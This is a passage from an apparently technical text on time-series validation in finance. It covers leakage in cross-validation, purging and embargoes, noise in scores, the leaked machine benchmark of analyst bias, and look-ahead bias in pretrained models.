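The corrections for search in the previous section take each test score as given. With a short history, that score often comes from cross-validation, which uses every month for both training and testing. On financial series, leakage between neighbouring months can make the score too high, and training on only part of an already small sample can make it too low. Noise can move it in either direction, often by more than the difference between a good model and a useless one. Since these errors can offset each other, a plausible score does not prove that the test was sound.

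### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Suppose a forecaster predicts the stock market's return over the next 12 months and records a new observation every month. The return from January to December shares 11 of its 12 months with the return from February to the following January. If monthly returns are independent, 12-month returns that start d months apart have a correlation of (12 − d)/12, or 0.92 for returns that start one month apart.

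Now the forecaster assigns the observations to five folds at random. For about 96% of the held-out observations, at least one neighbour is in the training data. A model that copied that neighbour's outcome would have an R² of 83%, although nobody could have predicted any of these returns. A flexible model can match an observation to its neighbour without using the date, because slow-moving predictors have almost the same values in both months.

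Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, measured this effect by generating 3,000 days of independent random returns and trying to predict the total return over the following 20 days. The inputs were four moving averages of past returns, and each forecast was the outcome of the training day with the most similar inputs. The true correlation between forecast and outcome was zero. Random five-fold cross-validation gave an estimate of 0.318, while using five folds of consecutive days gave 0.004.

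Both schemes trained on equal amounts of data from after the test period, but random folds put that data next to the test days. Li then varied the distance by removing all training days within a set number of days of each test day. With only the test day removed, the false correlation was 0.34. It fell to 0.13 with two days removed on each side, 0.07 with four and 0.01 with ten. It was gone with 14, although the outcomes still overlapped slightly.

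AI agents make the same mistake when they build forecasting models. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), who work for the company Everesteer, gave agents running on four Claude models futures data with the dates and contract names hidden. The agents had to use 178 predictors to forecast how each contract's return over 20 trading days would rank against the others. They chose their own validation method in most runs and reported their own scores. The researchers then scored the predictions on four later periods of about a year each.

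In 28 runs the agent held out randomly chosen days. In 26 of these, the correlation it reported was more than 0.2 above the one its predictions achieved later. Actual scores were usually a little above 0.1, so the reported scores were about three times as high. In the 115 runs that validated on a later stretch of days, the median difference (reported minus actual) was −0.009. When the instructions prescribed cross-validation with a gap between training and test days, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.049.

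Most agents picked their own method, so the comparison was not randomised, and weaker agents may have picked worse methods. But a poor model should score badly both in validation and afterwards, so weak modelling alone would not create such a gap between the two. A harder market in the later periods would have lowered the scores of the time-ordered runs too. Several agents on the two strongest models noticed the leak and switched to a split that kept neighbouring days apart.

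### Purging, embargoes and what they cost

The simplest defence is to use blocks of consecutive months as folds, so that only months near the edge of a block have close neighbours in the training data. Marcos López de Prado's 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* added two steps. Purging removes every training observation whose outcome period overlaps that of a test observation. An embargo also removes some training observations just after the test block, because serial correlation can still connect them to it.

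Combinatorial purged cross-validation, from the same book, holds out several blocks at once and repeats the test for every combination. Holding out two of six blocks at a time gives 15 combinations, with each block used as test data in five of them. The researcher can join these results into five complete simulated histories and see how much performance varies between them. The histories are not independent, however, because they all contain the same market returns.

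A walk-forward test also needs a gap between the training and test data. At the end of 2020, a forecaster doesn't yet know the return for the year that began in June 2020, so the model can't train on it.

The table compares the schemes using 120 overlapping annual returns, one for each month of a ten-year period. The last column gives the number of test outcomes that share at least one month with a training outcome.

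| Scheme | Training observations per fit | Observations tested | Tested with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random folds | 96 | 120 | 120 |
| Five consecutive blocks | 96 | 120 | 88 |
| Five blocks, purged | 74–85 | 120 | 0 |
| Five blocks, purged, six-month embargo | 68–85 | 120 | 0 |
| Combinatorial purged, two of six blocks | 36–69 | 120, five times each | 0 |
| Walk-forward over the second half | 49–108 | 60 | 0 |
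| Last 24 observations held out | 85 | 24 | 0 |

Consecutive blocks alone were enough in Li's simulation, because each block had 600 days and outcomes overlapped for at most 20. Here the blocks have 24 months and outcomes overlap for up to 11, so most observations in a block are close enough to its edges to overlap with a neighbouring block. Purging the overlapping observations solves this but removes as much as a quarter of the training data. The combinatorial scheme sometimes trains on only 36 observations, which contain about three independent annual returns.

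Li recommends leaving a gap between the training and test data equal to the length of the outcome period plus two to three times the half-life of the series' autocorrelation. For a predictor with a monthly autocorrelation of 0.98, the half-life is about 34 months, so the gap would be roughly 80 to 115 months, which is too long for a ten-year sample. However, the rule is meant for the worst case, and a persistent predictor does not always cause leakage.

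Forecasting next month's return instead of next year's avoids the overlap, so purging removes no training data. The forecaster loses little information, because overlapping annual returns are made up of the same monthly returns, each counted twelve times.

### When ordinary k-fold is valid

Christoph Bergmeir, Rob Hyndman and Bonsoo Koo proved in 2018 that ordinary k-fold cross-validation works for some time series. Their result covers purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values. The model's errors must be uncorrelated over time, and the series must be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change.

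Cross-validation can work even when the training data contain the held-out return. Suppose a forecaster holds out March and trains on April. April's row lists the March return among its inputs, but the model uses that row only to learn how April's return depends on March's. If the errors are uncorrelated, knowing April's error doesn't help predict March's, so training on April's row doesn't help the model predict the March return.

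Overlapping outcomes violate the condition that errors be uncorrelated, because neighbouring outcomes cover most of the same months. A model too simple to capture the persistence in the series also violates it, because that persistence remains in the errors. A standard test for autocorrelated errors should detect both problems. The test is less useful when returns contain a hidden, slowly moving expected return. Ferson and colleagues found that the resulting autocorrelation is usually too weak to notice.

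Nikolopoulos tested for leakage in forecasts of stock market volatility, which seems prone to leakage because it is far more persistent than returns. Using daily data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, he predicted each day's volatility with a lasso regression on volatility over the past day, week and month, plus 20 past daily returns. The R² was almost the same with random folds (0.212) as in a walk-forward test (0.211). A simpler regression on only the three volatility measures did slightly better, with 0.238.

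Bergmeir and his co-authors' condition probably explains this. The one-day outcomes do not overlap, and the three volatility measures capture most of the persistence, so little of it should remain in the errors. A penalised linear model also can't memorise individual dates the way Li's model did.

The matching R² scores are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem. The typical error was about a third larger in the walk-forward test than with random folds. Because R² was the same in both, the variance of the outcomes must have been about 77% higher in the walk-forward data, so the two scores evidently come from different periods. If volatility was easier to predict in the later period, that could have hidden some leakage. Scoring both methods on the same days would settle this.

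Paskaramoorthy, van Zyl and Gebbie (2025), in *The bias of IID resampled backtests for rolling-window mean-variance portfolios*, studied a rule that uses the average and variance of an asset's last 60 monthly returns to set how much of it to hold. They simulated 480-month histories, with settings based on 153 US factor portfolios, and ran the rule on each history before and after shuffling its months.

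The shuffled Sharpe ratios were mostly too low because the simulated assets had some real momentum, which the rule exploited and shuffling destroyed. But the median bias was only 0.09 of the backtest's standard error with constant volatility, and 0.16 with changing volatility. The median bias was about three times as large for portfolios of 40 assets as for a single asset.

In the actual factor returns, shuffling raised many of the Sharpe ratios. This tended to happen where high returns over the previous 60 months were followed by slightly lower returns, so the rule did worse in the original order. A test at the 5% level found a significant difference for only 3% of the factors, but the backtests were so noisy that the test would miss a small bias.

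Shuffling did little harm here because the returns did not overlap and a 60-month average cannot pick out individual dates. In the futures test, the outcomes did overlap and most agents used flexible models, mainly gradient-boosted trees, so holding out random days nearly always inflated the score. A forecaster can therefore judge the risk in advance from how long the outcome period is and how flexible the model is.

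### Leaving data out can make scores too low

Take the simplest possible forecast, the average of past returns, and test it by leave-one-out cross-validation. Let ȳ be the average of all T returns. After removing month i, the average of the others is

(Tȳ − yᵢ) / (T − 1)

Suppose leave-one-out cross-validation is used to test a model that forecasts each month's return, yᵢ, as the average of the other months' returns. Removing a higher return leaves a lower average, so the forecast falls linearly as yᵢ rises. The correlation between the forecasts and the held-out returns is therefore exactly −1 for any sample in which the returns are not all equal.

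The forecast error is

yᵢ − (Tȳ − yᵢ)/(T − 1) = [T/(T − 1)] × (yᵢ − ȳ)

so every error is slightly larger than the return's distance from the full-sample average. The R² measured against that average is therefore

R² = 1 − [T/(T − 1)]²

For 12 observations, this gives 1 − (12/11)² ≈ −19%. For 60, it gives −3.4%, which is most of the −4.1% that Tipton's formula gave for a regression with one real predictor. Even 600 monthly observations give −0.33%, enough to offset a third of a real signal of 1%.

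The effect on directional forecasts can be worse. Suppose the market rose in six of 12 months and fell in the other six, and the model predicts whichever direction was more common in its training data. When the forecaster holds out a month when the market rose, the training data contain five rises and six falls, so the model predicts a fall. When the forecaster holds out a month when the market fell, the model predicts a rise, so it is wrong in all 12 months.

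The remedy for R² is to compare the model's forecasts with the average of the months used to train it, so that the historical average scores exactly zero. Many programs instead compare each fold's forecasts with the average of that fold's outcomes, which no forecaster could have known, and then average the R² values across folds. With 60 independent monthly returns in five folds, this method would give the historical average an expected R² of about −14%.

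Leave-one-out correlation has a bias that is not easy to correct. A ridge regression with an intercept and a very heavy penalty makes forecasts close to the training average, so its leave-one-out correlation with outcomes can be close to −1. Squared error does not have this problem, but a researcher who chose the penalty by correlation would tend to reject heavy penalties, which are often the best choice when the signal is weak.

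Cross-validation also tests models trained on less data than the final model. In the first section, a predictor that explained 1% of the variance needed 99 months of training data to forecast as well as the historical average. If the forecaster has 120 months, the final regression has an expected R² of about +0.18%. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 96 months at a time and gives an expected score of −0.03%, while a walk-forward test over the second half gives about −0.14%. Both results would lead the forecaster to drop a predictor that helps slightly.

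Li points out that this bias also affects the choice between models. A complicated model usually gains more from extra data than a simple one, so tests on reduced samples favour simple models. With returns, the usual mistake is to choose a model that is too complicated, so this may do more good than harm.

### How noisy the scores are

A forecaster who gets the market's direction right in 53% of months has some skill, if rises and falls are equally common. By Zhang's formula, 53% corresponds to an R² of about 0.23%. To distinguish it from 50%, the three-point gap should be at least two standard errors. The standard error of a success rate near one half is 0.5/√n for n months, so

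2 × 0.5/√n = 0.03, which gives n ≈ 1,100

With 60 months of forecasts, the share of months a coin toss calls correctly has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so a forecaster who tosses a coin will often score anywhere between 40% and 60%. For the stock market, the benchmark should also be higher than 50%. If returns are normally distributed and the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.51, as it was for the US market from 1931 to 2020, someone who always predicts a rise is right in about 56% of months.

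Comparing Sharpe ratios also requires long records. Few real strategies differ by as much as 0.5 in annual Sharpe ratio, and Paskaramoorthy and colleagues calculate that it takes about 400 months of data to have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference that large.

A properly separated test period can still mislead. In the futures test, Bencsik and colleagues left a gap of 41 trading days after the training data, followed by a practice period and then the four periods that counted. On the practice period, 96% of the valid runs had negative scores. On the later data, 98% of them had positive scores in all four periods. The split had no apparent leak, but the usual patterns happened to reverse during the practice period. An agent that relied on that period would have rejected a good model. The similar results from nearly two hundred runs amount to little more than one observation, because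 all the runs were tested on the same market.

When a forecaster picks the model with the best cross-validation score, noise in the scores biases the winning score upward. If ten useless and unrelated models each have 60 months of test results, the best will have a directional accuracy of about 60% on average. The same selection bias affects backtests. Li notes that leakage makes it worse, because a search tends to pick the model whose score the leak inflates most.

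### Why more folds do not bring more evidence

In five-fold cross-validation, any two of the five models share three quarters of their training data. Each month serves as test data for one model and as training data for the other four, so an unusual month affects every score. Researchers nevertheless commonly treat the scores as results of separate experiments and calculate a standard error from their spread.

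Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, start from a formula for repeated random splits. If one split gives a score with variance σ², and the scores from two splits have covariance τ, the average over K splits has variance

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

More splits shrink the first term towards zero, but the second approaches τ. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, who derived the formula in 2003, suggested that τ is roughly σ² times the share of data in the test set. By that estimate, with a fifth of the data in each test set, five splits reduce the variance to 0.36σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.2σ².

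The usual standard error leaves out τ. On the same approximation, it is too small by a factor of 1.5 with five splits and about 7 with 200. A forecaster can therefore make a score look as precise as they like by repeating the splits. Nadeau and Bengio also proved that none of the usual formulas, which use averages and squares of the individual test errors, can give an unbiased estimate of the true variance.

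Eve and colleagues found that repeated splitting helps more than the approximation implies. In simulations, 200 splits made the score as precise as one from a single test set about five times larger for ridge regression, and 15 times larger for a model with random features. On medical images and text, 20 splits matched a single test set up to about 11 times larger. They recommend splitting repeatedly and give a way to estimate from the first few splits whether more are worth the computing time.

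This advice may not carry over well to returns. The study assumes independent observations, and overlapping returns are not independent, so repeating cross-validation on them would measure an inflated score very precisely. Repetition also works by averaging out differences between the trained models, so it can't remove errors they share. When the market falls 10% in a month on unexpected news, for example, every model makes nearly the same error. Extra splits are more useful for comparing a model's errors with the benchmark's, because much of the shared error then cancels.

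### Choosing a penalty with one month of data

In the 12,000-feature model, the ridge penalty determines how far the forecast can move from the 12-month average. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty each month using one month of validation data, they selected the largest available value in 47.68% of months. One might read this as evidence against the predictors in almost half the months, or as evidence that they were useful in the rest.

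Choosing the penalty by its error in a single validation month is much like choosing between the largest and smallest penalties at random. The largest penalty gives a forecast close to the average return. Suppose the smallest penalty's forecast is half a percentage point higher and the others are roughly in between. The largest penalty then has the smallest error if the month's return is below the average, and the smallest penalty does if the return is more than half a point above it. If returns are unpredictable and have a monthly standard deviation of 4%, the largest penalty is chosen in about 50% of months, the smallest in about 45%, and one in between in the remaining 5%.

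Real predictability would hardly change this. Suppose the lightly penalised forecast captured everything predictable and the population R² were 1%. The return would fall on the same side of the average as the forecast in about 53% of months, so the largest penalty would still win in about 47%. The observed 47.68% is consistent with both no predictability and an R² of 1%.

Guo and colleagues also prove that cross-validation chooses the penalty well in large samples. As the numbers of months and features grow at a fixed ratio, the leave-one-out error approaches the true forecast error for all penalties in a bounded range, so the forecast with the chosen penalty comes to do as well as one with the best penalty. They prove separately that if the features have no predictive power, the best penalty is infinite.

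The theorem is consistent with the 47.68%. If the features are useless, the largest penalty was the right choice every month, and the procedure failed to select it more than half the time because it relied on one noisy observation. Averaging over many months fixes this in large samples, but a 12-month window is too short for that. The proof also assumes independent errors with constant variance. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that real returns and predictors behave differently and that the window is short, and they leave a theory for those conditions to future work.

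### Training data, test coverage and time order

A forecaster would like to train on nearly all the data, test on nearly all of it, and never train on the future. Li proves that no scheme can do all three. Let α be the smallest share of the data that any of the models trains on, β the share that serves as test data at some point, and Λ the largest share of the data that any model uses from after the start of its test period. Then

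α + β ≤ 1 + Λ

If no model trains on the future, Λ is zero and α + β can be at most 1, because the model for the earliest test month can train only on the months before it, and all testing happens from that month on. A walk-forward test over the second half of the data has α = β = 0.5. Its later models have more data to train on, so with frequent refitting the average training share is about 0.75. Five-fold cross-validation reaches α = 0.8 and β = 1, but only by training on future data, with Λ = 0.8.

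Li's second result puts an upper limit on the damage from training on data later than the test month. The limit depends on how close that data is to the test month and how quickly dependence in the series fades, but not on the amount of later data. An embargo works by increasing the distance between the two, but it leaves less data for training. Because the limit allows for the worst possible model, a forecaster can't use it to estimate how much a particular score is inflated.

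Li's noise experiment shows that low coverage makes estimates less precise. Testing on only the last fifth of the data gave a correlation of 0.044 with a standard error of 0.028. Purged five-fold cross-validation gave 0.000 with a standard error of 0.012. The ratio of the standard errors is close to √5, as expected from testing on a fifth as much data.

An embargo does not help when the market changes. Many predictors in Welch and Goyal's data worked until the mid-1970s and failed afterwards. A cross-validated model that forecasts 1980 has also trained on data from 1990 and 2000, so its forecast uses information about the later market. Its score measures whether a relationship existed over the whole period, and for these predictors it can differ from the result of a walk-forward test, which measures whether an investor could have used the relationship at the time.

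The most favourable evidence for combinatorial purged cross-validation comes from *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* (2024), in which Hamid Arian, Daniel Norouzi Mobarekeh and Luis Seco compared validation schemes on artificial markets. Their simulated prices had changing volatility, sudden jumps, short bursts of drift and switches between market regimes. The combinatorial scheme did best, with a lower probability of backtest overfitting and better deflated Sharpe ratios than ordinary or purged k-fold. Walk-forward testing was especially poor at preventing false discoveries.

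That ranking makes sense if the same regimes keep coming back. A model can then learn about a regime from later years as well as earlier ones, and a walk-forward test gives up data for no benefit. If traders remove a pattern permanently, though, training on later years gives the model information that no investor could have had at the time. The simulations show, as the counting argument implies, that walk-forward tests are noisy and waste data, but not that a forecaster can skip them when trying to predict live performance.

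### Which scheme for which purpose

Ordinary k-fold cross-validation with consecutive blocks is usually good enough for choosing a penalty or comparing a few models of next month's return. It uses the data well, and one-month returns don't overlap, so there are no overlapping observations to purge. The forecaster should compare the model's squared errors with those of a forecast equal to the average return over the same training months, and check the model's errors for autocorrelation.

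When outcomes overlap, cross-validation needs purging and an embargo. Li suggests first checking that the resulting gaps will take up only a small share of the data. He approximates this share as k(2H + h)/T for k folds, an outcome period of H, an embargo of h and T observations. With five folds, 3,000 days, 20-day outcomes and a 20-day embargo, the share is 10%. For the ten years of annual returns in the table, with a six-month embargo, it is 125%. The approximation overstates the share in that case, but the sample is still too short for this design. Using fewer folds helps a little, and forecasting monthly returns instead helps much more.

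Combinatorial purged cross-validation suits a researcher who has a long data series and wants to know how much a strategy's result depends on the choice of training years. The spread between its simulated histories helps measure this dependence, but it understates the uncertainty about the future because all the histories use the same market returns.

Estimating live performance requires a walk-forward test that repeats the whole procedure at each step, including the choice of penalty. Li advises reporting the score for each training length instead of a single average. If scores improve steadily as the training window grows, the average probably understates the final model's performance, although a change in the market can produce the same pattern.

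Whatever cross-validation scheme they use, forecasters should keep a final stretch of data out of all tuning. Two years of monthly returns are too few to distinguish 53% accuracy from 50%, so a good result on them proves little. But leakage tends to inflate the cross-validated score by much more than that. A model with a cross-validated R² of 83% and an R² of about zero on the last two years almost certainly had a leak.

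With only 60 months of data, none of these schemes can choose reliably between models of a weak signal. It may be better to set the penalty in advance, using a plausible guess at the population R². In the one-predictor example in the first section, even a guess five times too high gave forecasts about as good as the historical average.

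## Machine forecasts of earnings as a measure of analysts' bias

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings per share, and on average their forecasts are too high. To measure how optimistic they are about one company at a given time, a researcher needs to know what an impartial, well-informed forecaster would have predicted. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, used a machine learning forecast in place of that prediction. They found that stocks with over-optimistic analyst forecasts did badly afterwards, but a later study attributed that result to leakage.

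### How the benchmark worked

Van Binsbergen and colleagues wanted a measure of analysts' bias that was available on the day of the forecast. Comparing forecasts with the earnings that companies later report comes too late for an investor to use. It also mixes bias with luck, since even an unbiased forecast looks optimistic if an unexpected event, such as a factory fire, reduces earnings.

Their data run from January 1986 to December 2019, with over a million monthly forecasts for US companies at each of five horizons, from one quarter to two years. The inputs were the company's latest earnings, its share price and returns, 67 financial ratios, four economic indicators and the analysts' own forecast. The model was a random forest of 2,000 decision trees, each fitted to a random 1% of the training data and at most seven splits deep. They chose these settings using data from 1986 and refitted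 the forest on a moving window of 12 months, or 24 for two-year forecasts. Longer windows gave similar results.

For each company and month, they defined

conditional bias = (analysts' forecast − machine forecast) / share price

The table shows average forecast errors in dollars per share, where a positive error means that the forecast was too high.

| Horizon | Average error, analysts | Average error, machine | Mean squared error, analysts | Mean squared error, machine |
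|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| One year | 0.154 | 0.027 | 0.686 | 0.670 |
| Two years | 0.384 | −0.004 | 2.009 | 1.897 |

The forest removed nearly all of the average optimism, but subtracting a constant from every analyst forecast would have been more accurate at the annual horizons. At one year, subtracting 15.4 cents lowers the mean squared error by 0.154², to 0.662, compared with the forest's 0.670. At two years, subtracting 38.4 cents lowers it to 1.862, compared with the forest's 1.897. A forecaster would know these constants only in hindsight, and the forest is more accurate than this kind of correction at the quarterly horizons. Still, its lead over analysts at one and two years is not evidence that it could identify which companies' forecasts were too optimistic.

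Van Binsbergen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups each month by the average conditional bias of analysts' forecasts across horizons. The group with the least optimistic forecasts then earned 1.32% a month and the group with the most optimistic lost 0.14%, a difference of 1.46 percentage points (t-statistic 5.1). Buying the first group and shorting the last earned an alpha of 1.54% a month (t-statistic 5.84) after adjustment for five common sources of stock returns. Companies with over-optimistic forecasts also issued more shares, as if their managers knew the shares were overpriced.

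### What the gap contains

Let A be the analysts' forecast, M the machine's, and μ the best forecast anyone could make from the machine's inputs. Then

A − M = (A − μ) − (M − μ)

The measured bias is the analysts' forecast error minus the machine's. A machine forecast that is too low therefore makes analysts look more optimistic than they are.

| Case | Analysts | Machine | Measured bias | True bias |
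|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect machine | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Overfitted machine | 2.10 | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Overfitted machine, unbiased analysts | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Leaking machine, unbiased analysts | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the company is about to report $1.50, and leaked information has moved the machine's forecast a fifth of the way there. On the day of the forecast, this case looks the same as the overfitting case in the row above. But the error from overfitting is unrelated to the coming news, so trading on it earns nothing on average. With leakage, the forecast is low because bad news is coming, so betting against the company makes money when it reports. A link between the measured bias and later returns is therefore good evidence against ordinary overfitting, but it isn't evidence against leakage.

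Even a tiny leak of future information into the machine's forecast can make the measured bias appear to predict returns. Suppose the forecast contains 1% of the coming news, and the news has a standard deviation of $0.80 a share, about the size of the one-year errors above. Let everything else that separates the two forecasts have a standard deviation of $0.20. The measured bias then has a correlation of about −0.04 with the news, and the news is 0.11 standard deviations worse for the most "optimistic" fifth of companies than for the least "optimistic" fifth. If the news typically moves share prices by 10% in the following month, the difference in returns is 1.1% a month. The same leak lowers the machine's squared error by only 2%, so it would not be noticeable in the accuracy figures.

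Van Binsbergen and colleagues ran a placebo test in which they replaced the machine forecast with the earnings that companies later reported. The returns were many times larger than with the machine forecast. They presented this as context for the size of their own results, but it also shows that knowing future earnings produces large returns in this design.

Even without leakage, their accuracy figures imply that the machine made sizeable errors of its own. If neither forecast contains future news, the difference between the two mean squared errors, which is 0.016 at one year, equals the difference between the forecasts' average squared distances from μ. The analysts' average squared distance is at least 0.154², or 0.024, so the machine's is at least 0.008. Its typical error was at least about 9 cents, compared with an average analyst bias of 15 cents.

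### What happened after the correction

*Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, 2025) examines why the random forest had produced a much larger alpha than older statistical methods. It attributes the difference to look-ahead bias, the leakage of information from after the forecast date. When this bias was removed, the alpha disappeared. Linear models forecast earnings as accurately as the forest and produced higher trading profits, and no other machine learning model or combination of models restored the predictability.

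The original article, by contrast, reported that linear models were less accurate than analysts, and that the profits from an earlier linear method vanished after the 2000s because researchers had picked its variables with hindsight. Van Binsbergen and colleagues believed they had avoided leakage by giving the random forest a broad set of variables every month. That protects against choosing variables with hindsight, but not against using data before they became public.

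Annual earnings can easily leak into a model's training data before they are published, as a hypothetical case shows. A company's financial year ends on December 31, 2004, and it reports its results in late February 2005. In January 2005, a researcher trains a model on the past 12 months of one-year forecasts. Most of this company's forecasts from those months are for its 2004 earnings, which nobody outside the company knows yet. If the researcher's program treats earnings as known from the end of the financial year, the model trains on them anyway. December's inputs are nearly identical to January's, and they are paired with the same 2004 earnings that the model is supposed to forecast in January.

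A tree with seven levels of splits has at most 128 final groups, so a forest like this one could not memorise thousands of companies individually. It could still learn before the announcements that small retailers, for example, had had a terrible year, and that would be enough to make the leak profitable.

The original authors have since posted a preprint titled *Corrigendum: Man versus Machine Learning*, dated January 2025, which Campbell, Ham and colleagues cite in *Expectations Matter*. A corrigendum is a correction authors make to their own work, so the original authors agree that some correction was needed.

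*Corrigendum* (Bianchi, Büchner and colleagues, 2021) revised a study that had used neural networks to predict bond returns with information not yet available when the forecasts were supposedly made. After the correction, the out-of-sample R² was lower but still statistically and economically significant.

Analysts' bias may still be relevant to returns, despite the loss of this alpha. Grinblatt, Jostova and Philipov (2023), in *Analyst Bias and Mispricing*, also predicted which earnings forecasts were too optimistic or too conservative, and found that trading on these predictions earned abnormal profits, especially in companies that are hard to value. Zhang and colleagues' result removes the support that one benchmark gave to the idea that bias is relevant to returns.

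### A million forecasts and 34 years

The one-year results cover 1.26 million forecasts, or about 3,100 companies a month, but the number of independent observations is far smaller. Each company's annual result is the outcome for roughly 12 monthly forecasts, and a recession or a jump in oil prices pushes the earnings of thousands of companies away from their forecasts at the same time.

If the forecast errors of N companies in one year have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as an average of this many independent errors:

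effective observations = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

One year of data on 3,000 companies with a pairwise correlation of 0.03 is equivalent to about 33 independent observations. With 6,000 companies the number is still about 33, because the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Adding companies averages out the shocks specific to each one, but not the shocks they all share that year.

The published figures imply that the analysts' errors are far from independent. Their average one-year error of 0.154 has a t-statistic of 6.24, so its standard error is about 0.025. Individual errors have a standard deviation of about 0.81, so the standard error would have been 0.0007 if all 1.26 million errors were independent. A standard error of 0.025 corresponds to roughly 1,100 independent observations over the 34 years, or 32 a year.

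Van Binsbergen and colleagues calculated that t-statistic with a method that allows for dependence, so it is not greatly overstated. The problem is in the training, because a random forest fitted to 12 months of data has thousands of companies to learn from, but only one year of the surprises that affect them all. Suppose analysts are always 15 cents too optimistic, and an unforeseen recession lowers every company's earnings by a further 40 cents. Their forecasts for that year are then 55 cents too high. A model trained on that year learns to subtract 55 cents, so the measured bias the following year is 55 cents, when the true bias is 15.

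The four economic indicators cannot prevent this, because each takes at most about a dozen values in a 12-month window, too few to show how recessions affect analysts' errors. The average measured bias rose sharply during the internet bubble and the financial crisis, but part of those peaks may reflect bad news from the previous months rather than analysts' optimism at the time.

Newer work also covers few downturns. A chart in the NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026) compares machine and analysts' forecasts with actual earnings growth from 2005 to 2023. Earnings fell sharply in 2008–2009 and in 2020, so the period provides only two severe tests of either kind of forecast, however many companies it covers.

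Ordinary estimation error for individual companies is probably the smallest of the three problems. A year of data has about 37,000 rows. Each tree trains on about 1% of them, or 370 rows, and averaging 2,000 trees smooths out most of the chance patterns any one tree learns. The table compares this error with the other two problems.

| Fault in the machine forecast | Does it create false return predictability? | Do more companies help? | Remedy |
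|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked outcomes | Yes | No | Date every figure by its publication |
| One year's common surprise | Not on average | Hardly | Train on more years |
| Accidents of single companies | Not on average | Yes | More data or a simpler model |

### How much depends on the specification

Zhu worked on the replication with Zhang and Linnainmaa, and Zhu's web page links to its code and data, so anyone can vary the choices that go into such a forecast. Campbell, Ham and colleagues showed separately how much these choices matter. According to the University of Georgia's *Can AI beat your analyst?*, they evaluated more than 3,000 configurations of machine learning models. About 80% of the resulting forecasts were less accurate than the analysts' own, so a researcher who picked one of these models without checking it would usually be comparing analysts' forecasts with less accurate ones.

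The most accurate version consistently beat analysts by correcting errors that were predictable mainly from analysts' earlier errors, the level of earnings they forecast and the share price. Its margin partly reflects luck, since it was the best of thousands of versions, although many of these were very similar. But the best configuration choices stayed the same over time, which would be unlikely if they had come out best by chance. The lead over analysts has narrowed in recent years but is still substantial among small companies.

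Campbell, Ham and colleagues also found that share prices already correct for most of the predictable bias, and correct for the rest within nine months. Investors evidently do not take analysts' forecasts at face value, which makes an alpha of 1.54% a month harder to believe.

Other study designs can even reverse the trend. Yuhan Ye builds each machine forecast only from information available on the date of the analyst's forecast. In that comparison, machines began less accurate than analysts but have improved faster, narrowing the gap. Richer information about a company tends to favour the analysts.

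### Checks for a fair benchmark

The first check is to give every number two dates, the period it describes and the day it became public, and to train the model only on outcomes that were public when the forecast was made. The researcher can then delay all outcomes by another month or quarter. Accuracy should decline a little, but if the trading profit collapses, it probably depended on early access to the data. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to daily stock data by changing one timing convention at a time and holding the rest of the backtest fixed. They found that the inflation in backtest results was highly selective, so a standard discount cannot correct for leakage.

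Nikolopoulos lists survivorship bias, the restriction of data to companies that lasted, among the common forms of leakage. A company that collapses before reporting has no reported earnings to train on, so a model fitted to complete records learns only from companies that survived. Its forecasts will tend to be too high, so comparing analysts' forecasts with them will understate the analysts' optimism.

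The machine forecast should also be more accurate than a linear model's forecast and the analysts' own forecast minus their average past error, both estimated using only data available at the time. If it isn't, its estimates of how analysts' bias differs between companies deserve little trust.

Finally, the researcher should regress outcomes on forecasts. In a regression of actual earnings on machine forecasts, a good benchmark has an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. This is an easy test to pass, because some companies earn $8 a share and others 50 cents, and any sensible forecast gets those differences roughly right. A more demanding version regresses the analysts' actual error on the error that the machine predicted:

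A − earnings = a + b × (A − M) + noise

If the machine's errors are unrelated to the analysts' bias, b is a calibration slope equal to the variance of true bias divided by the sum of the variances of true bias and machine error. If true bias and machine error each have a standard deviation of 10 cents, b is 0.5, and a measured bias of 20 cents means a true bias of 10 cents on average. The standard error of b has to allow for dependence within each year, or it will be far too small.

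Leakage can make a bad benchmark pass this test. In the same example, if the news has a standard deviation of 80 cents and 1.6% of it leaks into the machine's forecast, the slope rises from 0.5 to 1.00, even though the machine's own error still accounts for half the variation in measured bias. The regression is therefore convincing only once the researcher has confirmed that the dates are correct, and preferably when it uses earnings that companies reported after the model was fixed. The original study stopped in 2019, so the results for 2020–2025 could be used, but they add only six years of surprises shared across companies.

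## Pretrained models and the shortage of unseen data

A pretrained model's parameters have already been estimated from a large amount of outside data. A forecaster with sixty monthly returns can use one without fitting anything, which seems to avoid the estimation error that spoils many forecasts from short series. Large language models learn from text and can forecast returns from news or figures. Time-series foundation models learn from many numerical series, such as electricity demand and road traffic, and can then forecast series that were not in their training data. With language models, test data become scarce instead of training data, because the text used to train the model may cover the years on which the forecaster tests it.

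### How later knowledge enters a backtest

A language model is trained on text up to a date called its training cutoff. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who asks a model whether the tone of a 2007 newspaper article about housing is optimistic. The article contains nothing from after 2007, but the model may call it negative because its training text also covered the 2008 crash. Dating the inputs carefully would have prevented the leak in the earnings forecasts, but it does not help here because the later information is in the model's parameters. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) calls this parametric look-ahead bias.

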